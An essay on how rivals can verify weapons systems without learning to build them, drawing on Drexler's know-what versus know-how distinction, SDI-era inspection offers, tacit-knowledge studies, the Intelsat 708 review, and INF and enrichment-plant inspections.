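# How Rivals Can Verify What a System Does Without Learning How to Build It

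## What is the difference between knowing what a system does and knowing how to build it?

Verification in arms control means checking whether a state's weapons and facilities match what the state claims about them. The inspector, often a rival, wants enough evidence to rule out a threat, while the host, whose system or site the inspector examines, wants to keep its designs, weak points and manufacturing methods secret. The host therefore needs to show enough to reassure the inspector without revealing so much that it might arm a competitor.

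The American engineer K. Eric Drexler distinguished the two in *Engines Of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom). In chapter 12 he proposed that the builders of a defence system let several countries inspect its "key designs, components, and production steps". The builders could do this without giving away all the technology, he wrote, "because know-what isn't the same as know-how". Know-what is knowledge of what a system can and cannot do, and to some extent of what it is. Know-how is the ability to build it. Most people, for example, know what their refrigerator does but could not build one.

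The same conflict arises over AI models. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that its developer sets during a long computation called training. The complication is that once training is finished, anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, without knowing how to train one. This gives the host the most reason to withhold the weights, which are also what an inspector would most like to examine. The host can at least identify which file is under discussion by giving the inspector a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file changes.

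### Active shields

Drexler came to inspection through the problem of defending against replicators, machines that copy themselves. In chapter 11, he considers the danger that somebody releases a harmful one. He thought walls and distance would fail easily, so he proposed an "active shield", an automated defence that would fight dangerous replicators roughly as white blood cells fight bacteria. In chapter 12, he widens the term to cover any automated or semi-automated system that protects without threatening, and applies it to nuclear missiles.

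Drexler's example is a set of devices in space that detect the launch of a thousand missiles, classify it as a probable first strike, and try to destroy the missiles in flight. If the system fires only at massive flights of missiles, its owner cannot use it to attack or to stop a rival from putting its own defences into orbit. The builders could also make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would command it from day to day. Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which hampers whichever army tries to cross.

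Such a shield reassures a rival only if the rival believes its restrictions will hold. Drexler acknowledged that it would use the technologies of weapons: sensors, trackers, lasers and homing projectiles. If its owner can switch off the firing rule or turn the lasers on a city, the shield is a weapon. A rival therefore has more reason to ask what the system cannot do than how well it stops missiles. Drexler likewise wrote that other nations should be able to verify what the system will do and, "more important", what it won't.

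The same chapter is pessimistic about verification in general. Drexler thought a worldwide ban on nanotechnology or AI would be almost impossible to enforce, because ordinary research leads to both in small steps, with no natural place to stop, and because replicators would be microscopic and AI software intangible. No inspector could be sure about every laboratory, or every hacker in a basement. Inspecting a shield is a much smaller job. The host has declared the system and wants others to believe its account, so the inspector has to examine one known thing instead of searching the world. But a successful inspection doesn't show whether the host has built something else elsewhere.

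Drexler wrote that the cooperating democracies could either build the shield by themselves and admit inspectors from other countries, or build it jointly with the Soviet Union and transfer only as much technology as cooperation and verification required. His notes suggest dividing joint work so that each group develops some of the components and no group could build and use a similar system alone. In the notes to chapter 11, he offered the Moon landing as a precedent of sorts, since no one person or team ever fully knew how to reach the Moon.

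Compartments protect secrets, but they can also hide what a partner needs to know. The limits of the whole system depend on how its parts fit together, so a team that supplies the sensors learns little about whether the lasers can point downwards. A joint project would still need people whom both sides trust to inspect work across the compartments, and the problem of inspection would therefore recur inside the project.

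Parts of the original scenario are out of date. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, reported that further study had removed any need for tiny self-replicating machines, since desktop-scale factories would be simpler and more efficient. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a later restatement, keeps the shield but makes it "multipolar", meaning that its components monitor one another and the rest can together overpower any that goes rogue. Automated enforcement must still be defensive, and someone must still verify that it is.

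### Four levels of knowledge

Drexler gave the argument behind the slogan in the notes to chapter 12, where he separated four things one can know about a device. He illustrated them by imagining that he handed the reader a plastic box.

1. What the device cannot do. A superficial look might convince you that the box cannot fly or shoot bullets.
2. What the device can do. A demonstration might then convince you that it works as a cordless telephone.
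3. What the device is. By opening it and tracing the circuits, you could form an excellent idea of what it is and of its operating limits.
4. How to make the device. After all this, you still would not necessarily know.

He wrote that each level is "(more or less) independent of the levels beyond it", so a person can learn the earlier levels without learning the later ones. Partners in a joint shield that relied on high-technology components would need to share knowledge "chiefly" of what the system cannot do and what it can do. That would require "at least limited sharing" of what the system is, but not necessarily any sharing of how to make it.

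The telephone example makes the lowest level of Drexler's ladder look easier to reach than it is. An inspector can easily see that a small plastic box has no room for the wings, engines or barrel it would need to fly or shoot. But if the worry is that the telephone secretly passes conversations to a third party, someone has to trace its circuits. Handling the box would not settle the question, and a demonstration would only show that the device did something else on one occasion. The knowledge that Drexler put lowest on the ladder, and called the essence of an active shield, can therefore require knowledge from the third level. This is probably why he conceded some sharing at that level, although he did not say how much would be enough.

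The scheme depends on how much an inspector has to learn about the design. It works if the inspector can rule out the forbidden uses with less information than a competent rival would need to copy the design. The definition of the four levels doesn't guarantee this. The proposal also contains some tension, because chapter 12 lists production steps among the things inspectors may see, while the notes say that nobody needs to share how to make the device. Both can hold only if watching a step leaves an inspector well short of being able to perform it, for instance because the step takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes with practice and that written designs don't convey.

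An inspector working from partial evidence can also get the answer wrong. The inspector may approve a system that breaks the agreed limits (a false acceptance) or accuse a host whose system keeps to them (a false alarm). With a missile shield, a false acceptance could leave a country open to surprise attack, while a false alarm could wreck an agreement that both sides were honouring. Being stricter or more lenient tends to reduce one error but increase the other. Better evidence can reduce both, but the host usually has to reveal more to provide it.

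Drexler did not work through these trade-offs, and he was open about how tentative the idea was. He wrote that it "may be possible" to devise inspections that give great confidence about a system's abilities without teaching anyone how to make it. Compartments could work "in principle", and so could a joint project with little technology transfer. He argued that such a procedure might exist but did not describe one. In the notes, he did not specify which instruments inspectors could bring, which measurements they could take home, or who would settle a dispute.

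### Offers to share or open missile-defence research

The proposal was part of a political debate at the time. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", which aimed to destroy missiles in flight. Six days later, on 29 March, he told reporters that a future president with a working defence "could offer to give that same defensive weapon" to the Soviet Union, to prove that neither side needed its missiles any longer. Asked about sharing research data with the Soviets straight away, Reagan said he hadn't given that any thought (Reagan Library, 1983).

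Drexler cited press coverage of Reagan's remarks and a proposal by the Princeton professor Richard Ullman for a joint defence programme with extensive sharing of technology. Both ideas were ways of reassuring a rival by giving it technology. Drexler suggested that reassurance might require sharing far less.

Soviet leaders wanted to know what the American system could not do. Westwick (2008) argues in *The strategic offense initiative?* that historians have paid too little attention to one of their fears, that lasers in orbit could strike the ground. This fear had some basis in physics. An orbiting 25-megawatt laser that could deliver a kilojoule per square centimetre to a rising missile might deliver similar energy to a target below, far more than enough to start fires or kill people. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough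 for missile defence could burn cities in minutes. But physicists from a US National Academy of Sciences committee, who briefed the State Department in March 1986, judged lasers inefficient for starting fires and thought such weapons feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones.

American officials therefore felt able to answer the Soviet worry with a statement about intentions. General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev had already rejected that kind of answer in a June 1985 letter to Reagan, which Westwick quotes. He wrote that states judge a weapon "by its capabilities, but not by public statements regarding its mission". Reagan agreed in his reply that such matters "cannot be taken on faith", and then assured Gorbachev that the United States did not intend to use the programme to gain an advantage.

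Inspection might not have helped here. If a laser could hit the ground, an accurate inspection would have confirmed the Soviet fear. Inspection can reassure a rival only when the builders have left out the dangerous ability, which is why Drexler wanted the limits to be part of the shield's design.

The American government did propose a form of inspection. In an address about his November 1985 Geneva summit with Gorbachev, which the history archive RRCHNM reproduces, Reagan described an offer of "a reciprocal program of open laboratories in strategic defense research". Soviet experts would see that SDI involved no offensive weapons, and American scientists would visit comparable Soviet facilities. Of the American offers, this came closest to the inspection in chapter 12. However, it covered research laboratories, and it came years before anyone had a finished system to examine.

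Reagan went further when the two leaders met again at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said on the second morning that the United States had proposed a binding treaty to share research that showed promise for defence. He argued that the technology would threaten no one if everyone had access to it. Gorbachev did not accept. He wanted both sides to commit for ten years to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement that restricted missile defences, and to keep SDI work inside laboratories, where testing and even mock-ups could continue. He would not revise the treaty as the Americans had proposed, and said that a country giving up nuclear arms had to be certain the other side "could not act behind the back of the other".

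Gorbachev's demand that SDI stay in the laboratory was a way of securing know-what. A defence that never leaves the laboratory cannot strike anything from orbit, whatever its design. The Soviet Union could therefore have ruled out such a strike without studying the design, as long as it was confident that nothing had left the laboratory. Reagan refused, saying he could not retreat from his pledge to the American people that SDI would contribute to disarmament and peace and would not be an offensive weapon. He also objected that the treaty limited protection instead of providing it.

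Visits began three years later. In July 1989 ten Americans, including two physicists and three members of Congress, toured the Soviet laser centre at Sary-Shagan in Central Asia. The Pentagon had once described a laser there as an operable anti-satellite weapon. The visitors concluded that it was probably too weak to damage American satellites, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex*. This is the first kind of knowledge on Drexler's ladder, and there is no sign that anyone came home able to build the laser. However, the visitors were judging one machine, on a tour that their hosts had arranged.

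The United States returned the gesture in September by inviting up to ten Soviet specialists to see the Alpha laser in California and a particle-beam project at Los Alamos. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists expected them to learn little they could not read in congressional hearings and trade magazines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Invites Soviets to Visit ‘Star Wars’ Facilities*. If he was right, the visit revealed almost no know-how, but it could not have given the guests much assurance either. In the newspaper's *Soviet Look at SDI Draws Interest, Ire*, the physicist Herbert York, a former test-ban negotiator, said he had at first suspected that officials chose the California site to keep visitors away from more advanced work.

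The Soviet delegation came in December, too late for its tour to explain why Moscow dropped its resistance to SDI. Westwick places the decisive retreat before a foreign ministers' meeting in Wyoming earlier that year. The American trip to Sary-Shagan did not settle the argument in Washington either. Henry Cooper, the chief American negotiator on space defence, disputed the claim that the Soviet programme was weaker than advertised. But he was confident that American intelligence had learned new things from the Soviet decision to open sensitive sites, "because they got closer".

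## Does inspecting a system teach a rival to build it?

Drexler's proposal works only if an inspector can learn what a device is without becoming able to make one, which are the third and fourth levels of his ladder. He illustrated this gap with an imaginary telephone. Sociologists and historians have studied people who tried to copy real lasers and bombs, some with only documents and others with a working example.

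Where the gap exists, it comes largely from tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes definitions by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of the University of Edinburgh, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it impersonally. Riding a bicycle is an example of tacit knowledge, since most people who can ride would struggle to explain how.

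### Copying a laser

The classic study, sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), traces how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure when earlier ones had managed about half that at most. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The case suited his purpose because few laboratories were involved, the work was recent, many of the differences between their lasers were visible, and it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

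Collins met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. On two occasions, people told Collins that they had failed to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

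A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Drexler wanted roughly the same from an inspection.

However, an inspection is a visit, and visits were one of the main ways the know-how spread. Collins gave an example in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A visitor could learn this at a glance,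 even if nobody mentioned it.

A host would find it hard to protect a design by covering up the sensitive parts, because hosts have not always known which parts those were. One laboratory gave out the equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found the work impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

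Visits were also an unreliable way to learn. Physicists often visited a laboratory that had built the laser, failed to build their own, and had to visit or telephone again. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. These physicists wanted to build the device, and many of their hosts were fairly open, so an inspector on a single escorted tour would presumably learn less.

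The study therefore supports Drexler's claim that someone can know what a device is without being able to make it, but it gives a host less reason to feel safe letting people in. It is also a single case, and Collins acknowledged that the TEA laser probably suited his argument unusually well, since the field was new and few of the physicists would have learned the relevant skills in training. He did not rule out that some laboratory might build the laser from published sources alone.

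### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, which states guard much more closely. Drawing on the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of weapons designers, they argued that nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented" if design work stopped and the designers died without training successors. A state that wanted the weapons again would have to go through something like the original process of invention, even if it had the old documents.

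Mackenzie and Spinardi's best-known evidence is the first Soviet bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans would test at Trinity Site in July. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of Mackenzie and Spinardi's research, recounts that Britain also took longer than the original project to copy the bomb, even though several British scientists had worked on it.

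I think it would be a mistake to put all of this delay down to missing skills.

The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had devastated, however skilled its bomb designers were. Britain had people with first-hand experience, which the Soviet programme lacked, but it still fell behind its original timetable. Their experience may have covered too little of the work, or something else may have caused the delay.

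The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, had fewer of these handicaps. The United States set it up in 1952, when it already had a nuclear industry, and its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, reports that their first two tests failed anyway, and that one left the test tower standing. But the Livermore designers were trying new designs and materials, so their failures are better evidence of inexperience than of the difficulty of copying. Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but that it will make early failures more likely and the programme slower and more expensive.

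The protection can also wear off. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy. A host who lets inspectors see a process today therefore takes the risk that its rivals will soon be able to buy the skill they lack.

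### Designing a bomb from public sources

From 1964 to 1967, Livermore's Nth Country Experiment tested whether newcomers without access to secrets "could produce a credible weapon design", according to a declassified passage quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory employed three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, one of whom replaced another partway through. They had basic computing and technical support but could use only unclassified information. The laboratory's own experts apparently judged that they had produced a credible design after three person-years of work, although the public version of the summary report is heavily redacted.

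This is a problem for a host who hopes to stay ahead by keeping a design secret, because a competent rival may be able to work out its own. But the physicists did not have to produce plutonium, machine it or assemble a device, and much of the practical skill lies in those steps. In Drexler's terms, they reached the third level for a bomb that existed only on paper, and the experiment did not test how far they were from the fourth. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

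The three physicists also had an advantage over the original designers, because they knew that an atomic bomb could work. Before the Trinity test, even Los Alamos scientists were unsure about the plutonium design. The inventors of the TEA laser had likewise persisted after being told that its principle could not possibly work. Most British physicists learned that it did work from a short note in *New Scientist*, which gave them a reason to try building one but not the instructions for doing so.

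An inspection meant to prove that a system works cannot avoid giving a rival this kind of help, because knowing that the system works is itself useful. An inspection that establishes only what a system cannot do, the first level of the ladder, need not reveal that it works. In practice, a host that has announced a working missile shield has probably already told its rivals that they should look into building one.

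### The Intelsat 708 review

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed 22 seconds after lift-off and destroyed Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. Within two weeks the state-owned launch company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, blamed a broken wire in the unit that measures the rocket's orientation. Insurers had paid out almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures and refused to cover the next launch without an independent review of this explanation.

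The launch company asked Wah Lim, a Loral vice-president, to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Daimler-Benz Aerospace and Loral's competitor Hughes, and retired experts from other Western organisations. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing in April and May, toured factories and test facilities, and commented on quality control. Loral had no export licence for this work, and no American official attended the meetings.

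The Chinese engineers thought the wire in the unit's inner frame had repeatedly disconnected and reconnected. The reviewers doubted this because a simulation based on the theory reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and nobody had explained why readings from another part, the follow-up frame, had stayed flat while the rocket veered. The Chinese engineers regarded those readings as bad data. In a report that Loral faxed to China in May, the reviewers wrote that the fault might lie elsewhere, including in the follow-up frame, and recommended testing each possibility.

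Ten days after receiving the final version, the Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame. They finished in about a month and traced the crash to failed wiring connections in the frame's power amplifier. They had listed a fault in that frame as a possible cause in March but then ruled it out, and the timing suggests that the reviewers persuaded them to reconsider it. The Defense Department concluded in 1996 that the review had "very likely" led the Chinese to the true cause.

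American agencies disagreed about how much harm this did. The CIA reported in June 1996 that the review had disclosed no significant missile technology or know-how to China's ballistic missile programme. The Defense Department's export-control agency concluded in 1997 that the review was likely to make both rockets and missiles more reliable. In 1998 a team from several agencies judged that this guidance system was unlikely to be used in future intercontinental missiles. The team was most worried that Chinese engineers had watched Western experts diagnose a failure and could apply the same methods to any rocket or missile. Loral denied that its participation had led to any of the improvements China announced.

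China later reported a long run of successful launches, but this can't settle the disagreement. By April 1997 its engineers were making 44 corrections, and nobody can tell how many they would have made without the review.

The State Department referred the matter to the Department of Justice, and the companies eventually settled. Loral settled in January 2002, according to Energy Daily's *Loral And U.S. Government Settle 1996 Chinese Launch Matter* (2002). FlightGlobal reported a $14 million fine, while other accounts put the settlement at $20 million. Hughes and Boeing agreed to a $32 million civil penalty in early 2003. The authorities had also investigated Hughes over its review of an earlier Chinese launch failure in January 1995.

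In this case the know-how passed from the visitors to the hosts, the opposite of what Drexler's host would fear. The Chinese engineers supplied the design details and the flight data, and the visiting experts taught them something by questioning their explanation. A state that sends its best engineers to inspect a rival's system therefore has its own secrets to protect. The inspectors could also learn from such a conversation if a host explained why a component had failed and how its engineers found out.

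### Technical data and technical assistance

Export-control law has had to address this problem because a state can restrict the sale of a missile and still lose the knowledge behind it. *Intangible Threats* (Montiel, 2025) divides such knowledge into technical data, which is written or recorded material such as blueprints, formulae, specifications and manuals, and technical assistance, which includes training, instruction, working knowledge and consulting.

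This resembles the distinction between know-what and know-how but doesn't match it exactly, because the legal categories depend on how knowledge is conveyed, while Drexler's levels depend on what the recipient can do with it. A blueprint mostly describes what a device is and a manufacturing manual explains how to make it, yet both count as technical data. An inspection agreement that banned visitors from taking documents away would restrict technical data but not conversation.

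American arms export rules can cover conversation because they regulate "defense services", meaning help that someone gives a foreign party with an item on the government's munitions list. State Department officials have explained that such help can violate the rules even if every fact in the conversation is public. For example, giving a foreigner an encyclopaedia article requires no licence, but an experienced engineer who produces the same article during a technical discussion may need one, because choosing it shows which facts matter to the problem.

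In 1996, a Loral official wrongly told the reviewers that without a licence they could still ask questions, accept or reject the Chinese conclusions, and discuss public information. Less than three weeks earlier, Loral had proposed a much stricter rule to the State Department for two forthcoming launches, under which its staff would neither comment nor ask questions during any failure analysis. That rule would have blocked the exchange that caused the trouble, but it would also have made an independent review impossible.

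### When an inspection leaks know-how

How much visitors learn depends heavily on what they can already do. Harvey (1994), in *Application of Verification to Dual-Use Technology Export Controls and Related Issues*, graded countries by their ability to make ballistic missiles. Some could not have absorbed the key technologies even if a supplier had provided them, while others could already copy the Scud, a short-range Soviet missile. Harvey found that skilled people from abroad helped missile programmes more than any other factor.

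The inspectors best able to spot a hidden capability are also the best able to learn from what they see. A member of the Canadian laboratory once recognised that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. He could see this only because he had built such lasers himself. Less experienced inspectors would learn less, but they would be easier to fool.

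It also matters whether inspectors can take anything away. An engineer who owns a Scud can dismantle it, measure every part, and go back to it whenever the copy fails. A visitor on a guided tour can do none of this, so the fact that rivals have copied captured or purchased weapons is poor evidence that inspection is dangerous. Collins suspected that laboratories had an unwritten rule that visitors could remember what they saw but not photograph it. AI models are an extreme case, because a copy of the weights is already a working system, and a rival can use even a model's outputs to train its own (distillation).

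Repeated visits weaken the protection that a guided tour offers. Laser builders who tried at home and failed came back with better questions, and the next answer helped them more than the first. A single inspection gives a rival no chance to test what it has learned and return with questions. But one visit only establishes what was there that day, and an agreement that lasts for years will usually need more. Sending different inspectors each time might help, though they could still share what they learned once they were home.

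Finally, hosts can limit what they explain. Some laser laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which protected them well against visitors who did not know what to ask. An inspection could similarly be limited to results, such as whether a laser can point at the ground, without any discussion of the reasons behind them. The Intelsat insurers would not have accepted this, because they needed to know the cause of the crash to judge whether the next rocket would fail too, and they could not judge that from a list of past launches.

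## What happened when inspectors watched rivals' production?

In the late 1980s the Soviet Union and the United States stationed inspectors at the gates of each other's missile plants. The inspectors could check what came out but had no right to enter. A few years earlier, a group of states with uranium enrichment plants had worked out how international inspectors could walk among their secret machines without learning to build them. Both arrangements limited the inspectors to a narrow question about what a plant was making. Because both involved repeated visits over years, they test Drexler's idea better than a single escorted tour of a laser laboratory does.

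Governments had little experience to draw on. Earlier American-Soviet treaties relied on satellites, sensors and other intelligence equipment that each side operated on its own. In 1963 the two countries banned all but underground nuclear tests, after failing to agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban would need (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Decades of Soviet refusals had also left American agencies with little outside research on inspection equipment. According to *Verification Technologies* (1991), an Office of Technology Assessment report to Congress, Sandia National Laboratories began studying in late 1983 how to monitor a factory gate and settled on a design only in late 1986. The government then gave the laboratory three months to build a full-scale demonstration.

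### The missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping or making ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The production ban was hard to check at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed.

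The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were easy to confuse. Their first stages were similar, their canisters had about the same size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in an object inside a closed canister in a railcar.

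Without the SS-25, the Soviet Union would have had no innocent explanation for a railcar carrying a missile of that size. Under the treaty, both countries would therefore lose the right to monitor the gates if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went twelve months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one.

Soviet negotiators themselves proposed letting the Americans weigh, measure and take images of the railcars. Under the final terms, up to 30 inspectors could live beside the plant and watch its exits around the clock for up to 13 years. They checked every vehicle and railcar that left. If a railcar was big enough to hold a banned missile, they measured it and its contents by hand. An X-ray system called CargoScan then measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage through the canister. Eight times a year, the Americans could also pick a missile and have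 the end of its canister opened to look inside.

The openings were meant to deter cheating, but they would have been weak protection on their own. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and one was an SS-20, inspectors who opened eight at random would have had a one-in-ten chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about two in three. Smuggling out a militarily useful number of missiles would therefore have been very risky, but one or two might have gone undetected, which is one reason to X-ray every missile.

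The Soviet hosts controlled almost everything else about the inspectors' stay. The American compound covered about two and a half acres, some 50 yards from the main exit. Inspectors could patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but Phyllis Sanders, a nurse on the team, later recalled that they had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound for any other reason, and that the hosts often refused. Soviet escorts attended every measurement. The inspectors wrote the results on forms both sides had agreed on, and each government kept an original copy of the reports.

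Up to 23 of the 30 inspectors worked for a contractor, a subsidiary of the defence company Hughes Aircraft. They included civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists and chefs. When an inspection requires only a narrow measurement, a country can send people who would learn little about missile design, since a technician can measure the length of a rocket stage about as well as a missile designer.

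The American plant at Magna, Utah, was under inspection mainly for reciprocity. Until 1987 it had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a missile that the treaty banned. The United States had no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so Soviet inspectors could use a much simpler test, which required only a measuring tape and a fixed rod. They had to examine cargo only if it was at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The Soviet Union had the right to install an X-ray system but decided not to.

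The size rule protected a lot of unrelated work. The plant was still busy, with 400 to 500 vehicles entering and leaving each week, and the wider complex made motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman missiles. The On-Site Inspection Agency (2019), which ran the American side of the inspections, describes how the United States built a single road for vehicles large enough to hold a banned stage. Inspectors could watch all other vehicles leave but had no right to know what they carried. This comes close to Drexler's first level of knowledge, what a device cannot do, because inspectors could rule out a Pershing II stage from an object's size alone, without learning what the object was.

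Inspectors could learn a little more from larger cargo. Soviet inspectors examined at least one rocket motor after it had left the plant, and an American linguist helped answer their questions. They could measure the motor and see its outside, but they could not watch workers mix the propellant or cast the motor. General Roland Lajoie, the agency's director, told reporters that American escorts would accompany the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

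### The dispute over CargoScan

The X-ray system wasn't ready when inspections began in July 1988. The Soviet Union had to approve the system's technical documents and finish a building for it, and the two governments didn't sign a memorandum setting out detailed procedures until December 1989. For the first 20 months, the Americans at Votkinsk therefore took measurements by hand, inspected opened canisters and used whatever other equipment they had managed to install.

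American engineers installed and tested the last part of the system, the X-ray source, in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about storing images on magnetic tape, the procedures for joint operation, and X-ray safety. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, who commanded the American site, answered each point by citing the treaty and the new memorandum, but the Soviet officials were not persuaded.

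The concern about the tapes is the easiest to connect with protecting a design. Inspectors needed only the dimensions of one stage to answer the treaty question, but an X-ray image of a modern missile might show other things. Engineers who took a recording home could also study it as often as they liked, while a laser physicist on a visit had to rely on memory.

On 1 March the Soviet side declared that a railcar carrying a missile was leaving the plant. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it had not yet accepted that CargoScan was operational. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound, where Americans watched it constantly while the two governments talked. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar away and that more would follow without scans.

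Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights. His team took photographs and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Two more missiles left that day after only manual inspection. The American secretary of state then protested formally to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days there, the experts agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed CargoScan to do, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The system was working by the end of March.

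Lifflander (2015), writing in the Moscow Times, attributes the crisis to a disagreement over whether the machine was ready. The Americans could not have been sure of this while the railcars were leaving, because a host that objects to an instrument for good reasons behaves, at first, much like one that wants to hide a banned missile. Colonel George Connell, another American commander at Votkinsk, had told a reporter that he was paid to be sceptical and that "everything is suspect".

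The dispute was less dangerous because the Americans had more than one way to check a missile. They lost the best evidence for three missiles, but they could still measure all three and look inside one canister. If CargoScan had been the only agreed check, the Soviet refusal would have left them with no evidence.

Technical changes settled the matter, but only because both governments wanted to keep the treaty. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), similarly concludes from several American-Soviet treaties that resolving compliance concerns often depends more on politics than on technique, and above all on whether the parties are committed to arms control.

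The method survived the dispute. The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons also provided for monitoring the perimeters of plants that made intercontinental missiles.

### Checking an enrichment plant

Enrichment plants posed a harder problem, because the secret machines were closer to what inspectors needed to check. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge raises this share slightly by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas, at high speed, and operators connect many centrifuges into cascades to raise it further. Most power reactors need uranium with a few per cent of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, classes uranium with 20 per cent or more as highly enriched. An operator can make highly enriched uranium with the same machines by changing how the cascades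 are connected.

The host most wants to hide its centrifuges. The United States and the Soviet Union could both already build long-range missiles, so what an inspector could learn at a gate was of limited value. But most countries cannot build a good centrifuge. If they learned how from an inspection, the ability to make bomb material would spread, which the IAEA is trying to prevent.

Inspectors can do much of their work outside the cascade halls. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how inspectors check the cylinders in which uranium arrives and leaves. They weigh a selection of cylinders, measure the thickness of the cylinder walls with ultrasound, and then use gamma-ray detectors, whose readings are affected by the walls, to measure the enrichment of the uranium inside. They then compare what went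 in with what came out and what is left. If the unexplained difference approaches 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA may ask for more checks, including measurements of uranium left in the cascades.

But the accounts could balance even if the operator were cheating. The operator could bring in undeclared uranium, feed it into the cascades through hidden equipment, and remove the enriched product the same way, without touching the declared cylinders. The IAEA wants to detect the production and diversion of as little as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month. Watching the gate would not help much, because that amount of uranium, unlike a missile stage, doesn't need a large vehicle.

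States that owned centrifuge plants argued with inspectors about access for more than a decade before the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, a six-party negotiation, produced a model approach in the early 1980s. One American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), examined a plant that the United States was planning at Portsmouth, Ohio. It identified three things to confirm: that the declared flows and stocks of uranium were correct, that the plant made no highly enriched uranium, and that its low-enriched uranium did not exceed the amount or enrichment the operator reported. The second mattered most because it alone concerned material that could go directly into a bomb.

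Gordon and colleagues considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures. They judged 84 feasible and gave ten strategies as examples for closer study. The most direct option would let inspectors carry radiation detectors into the hall. A more protective option would let inspectors install the detectors, which plant staff would then maintain by swapping sealed modules while the inspectors checked the signals from outside. In another version, plant staff would also install the detectors.

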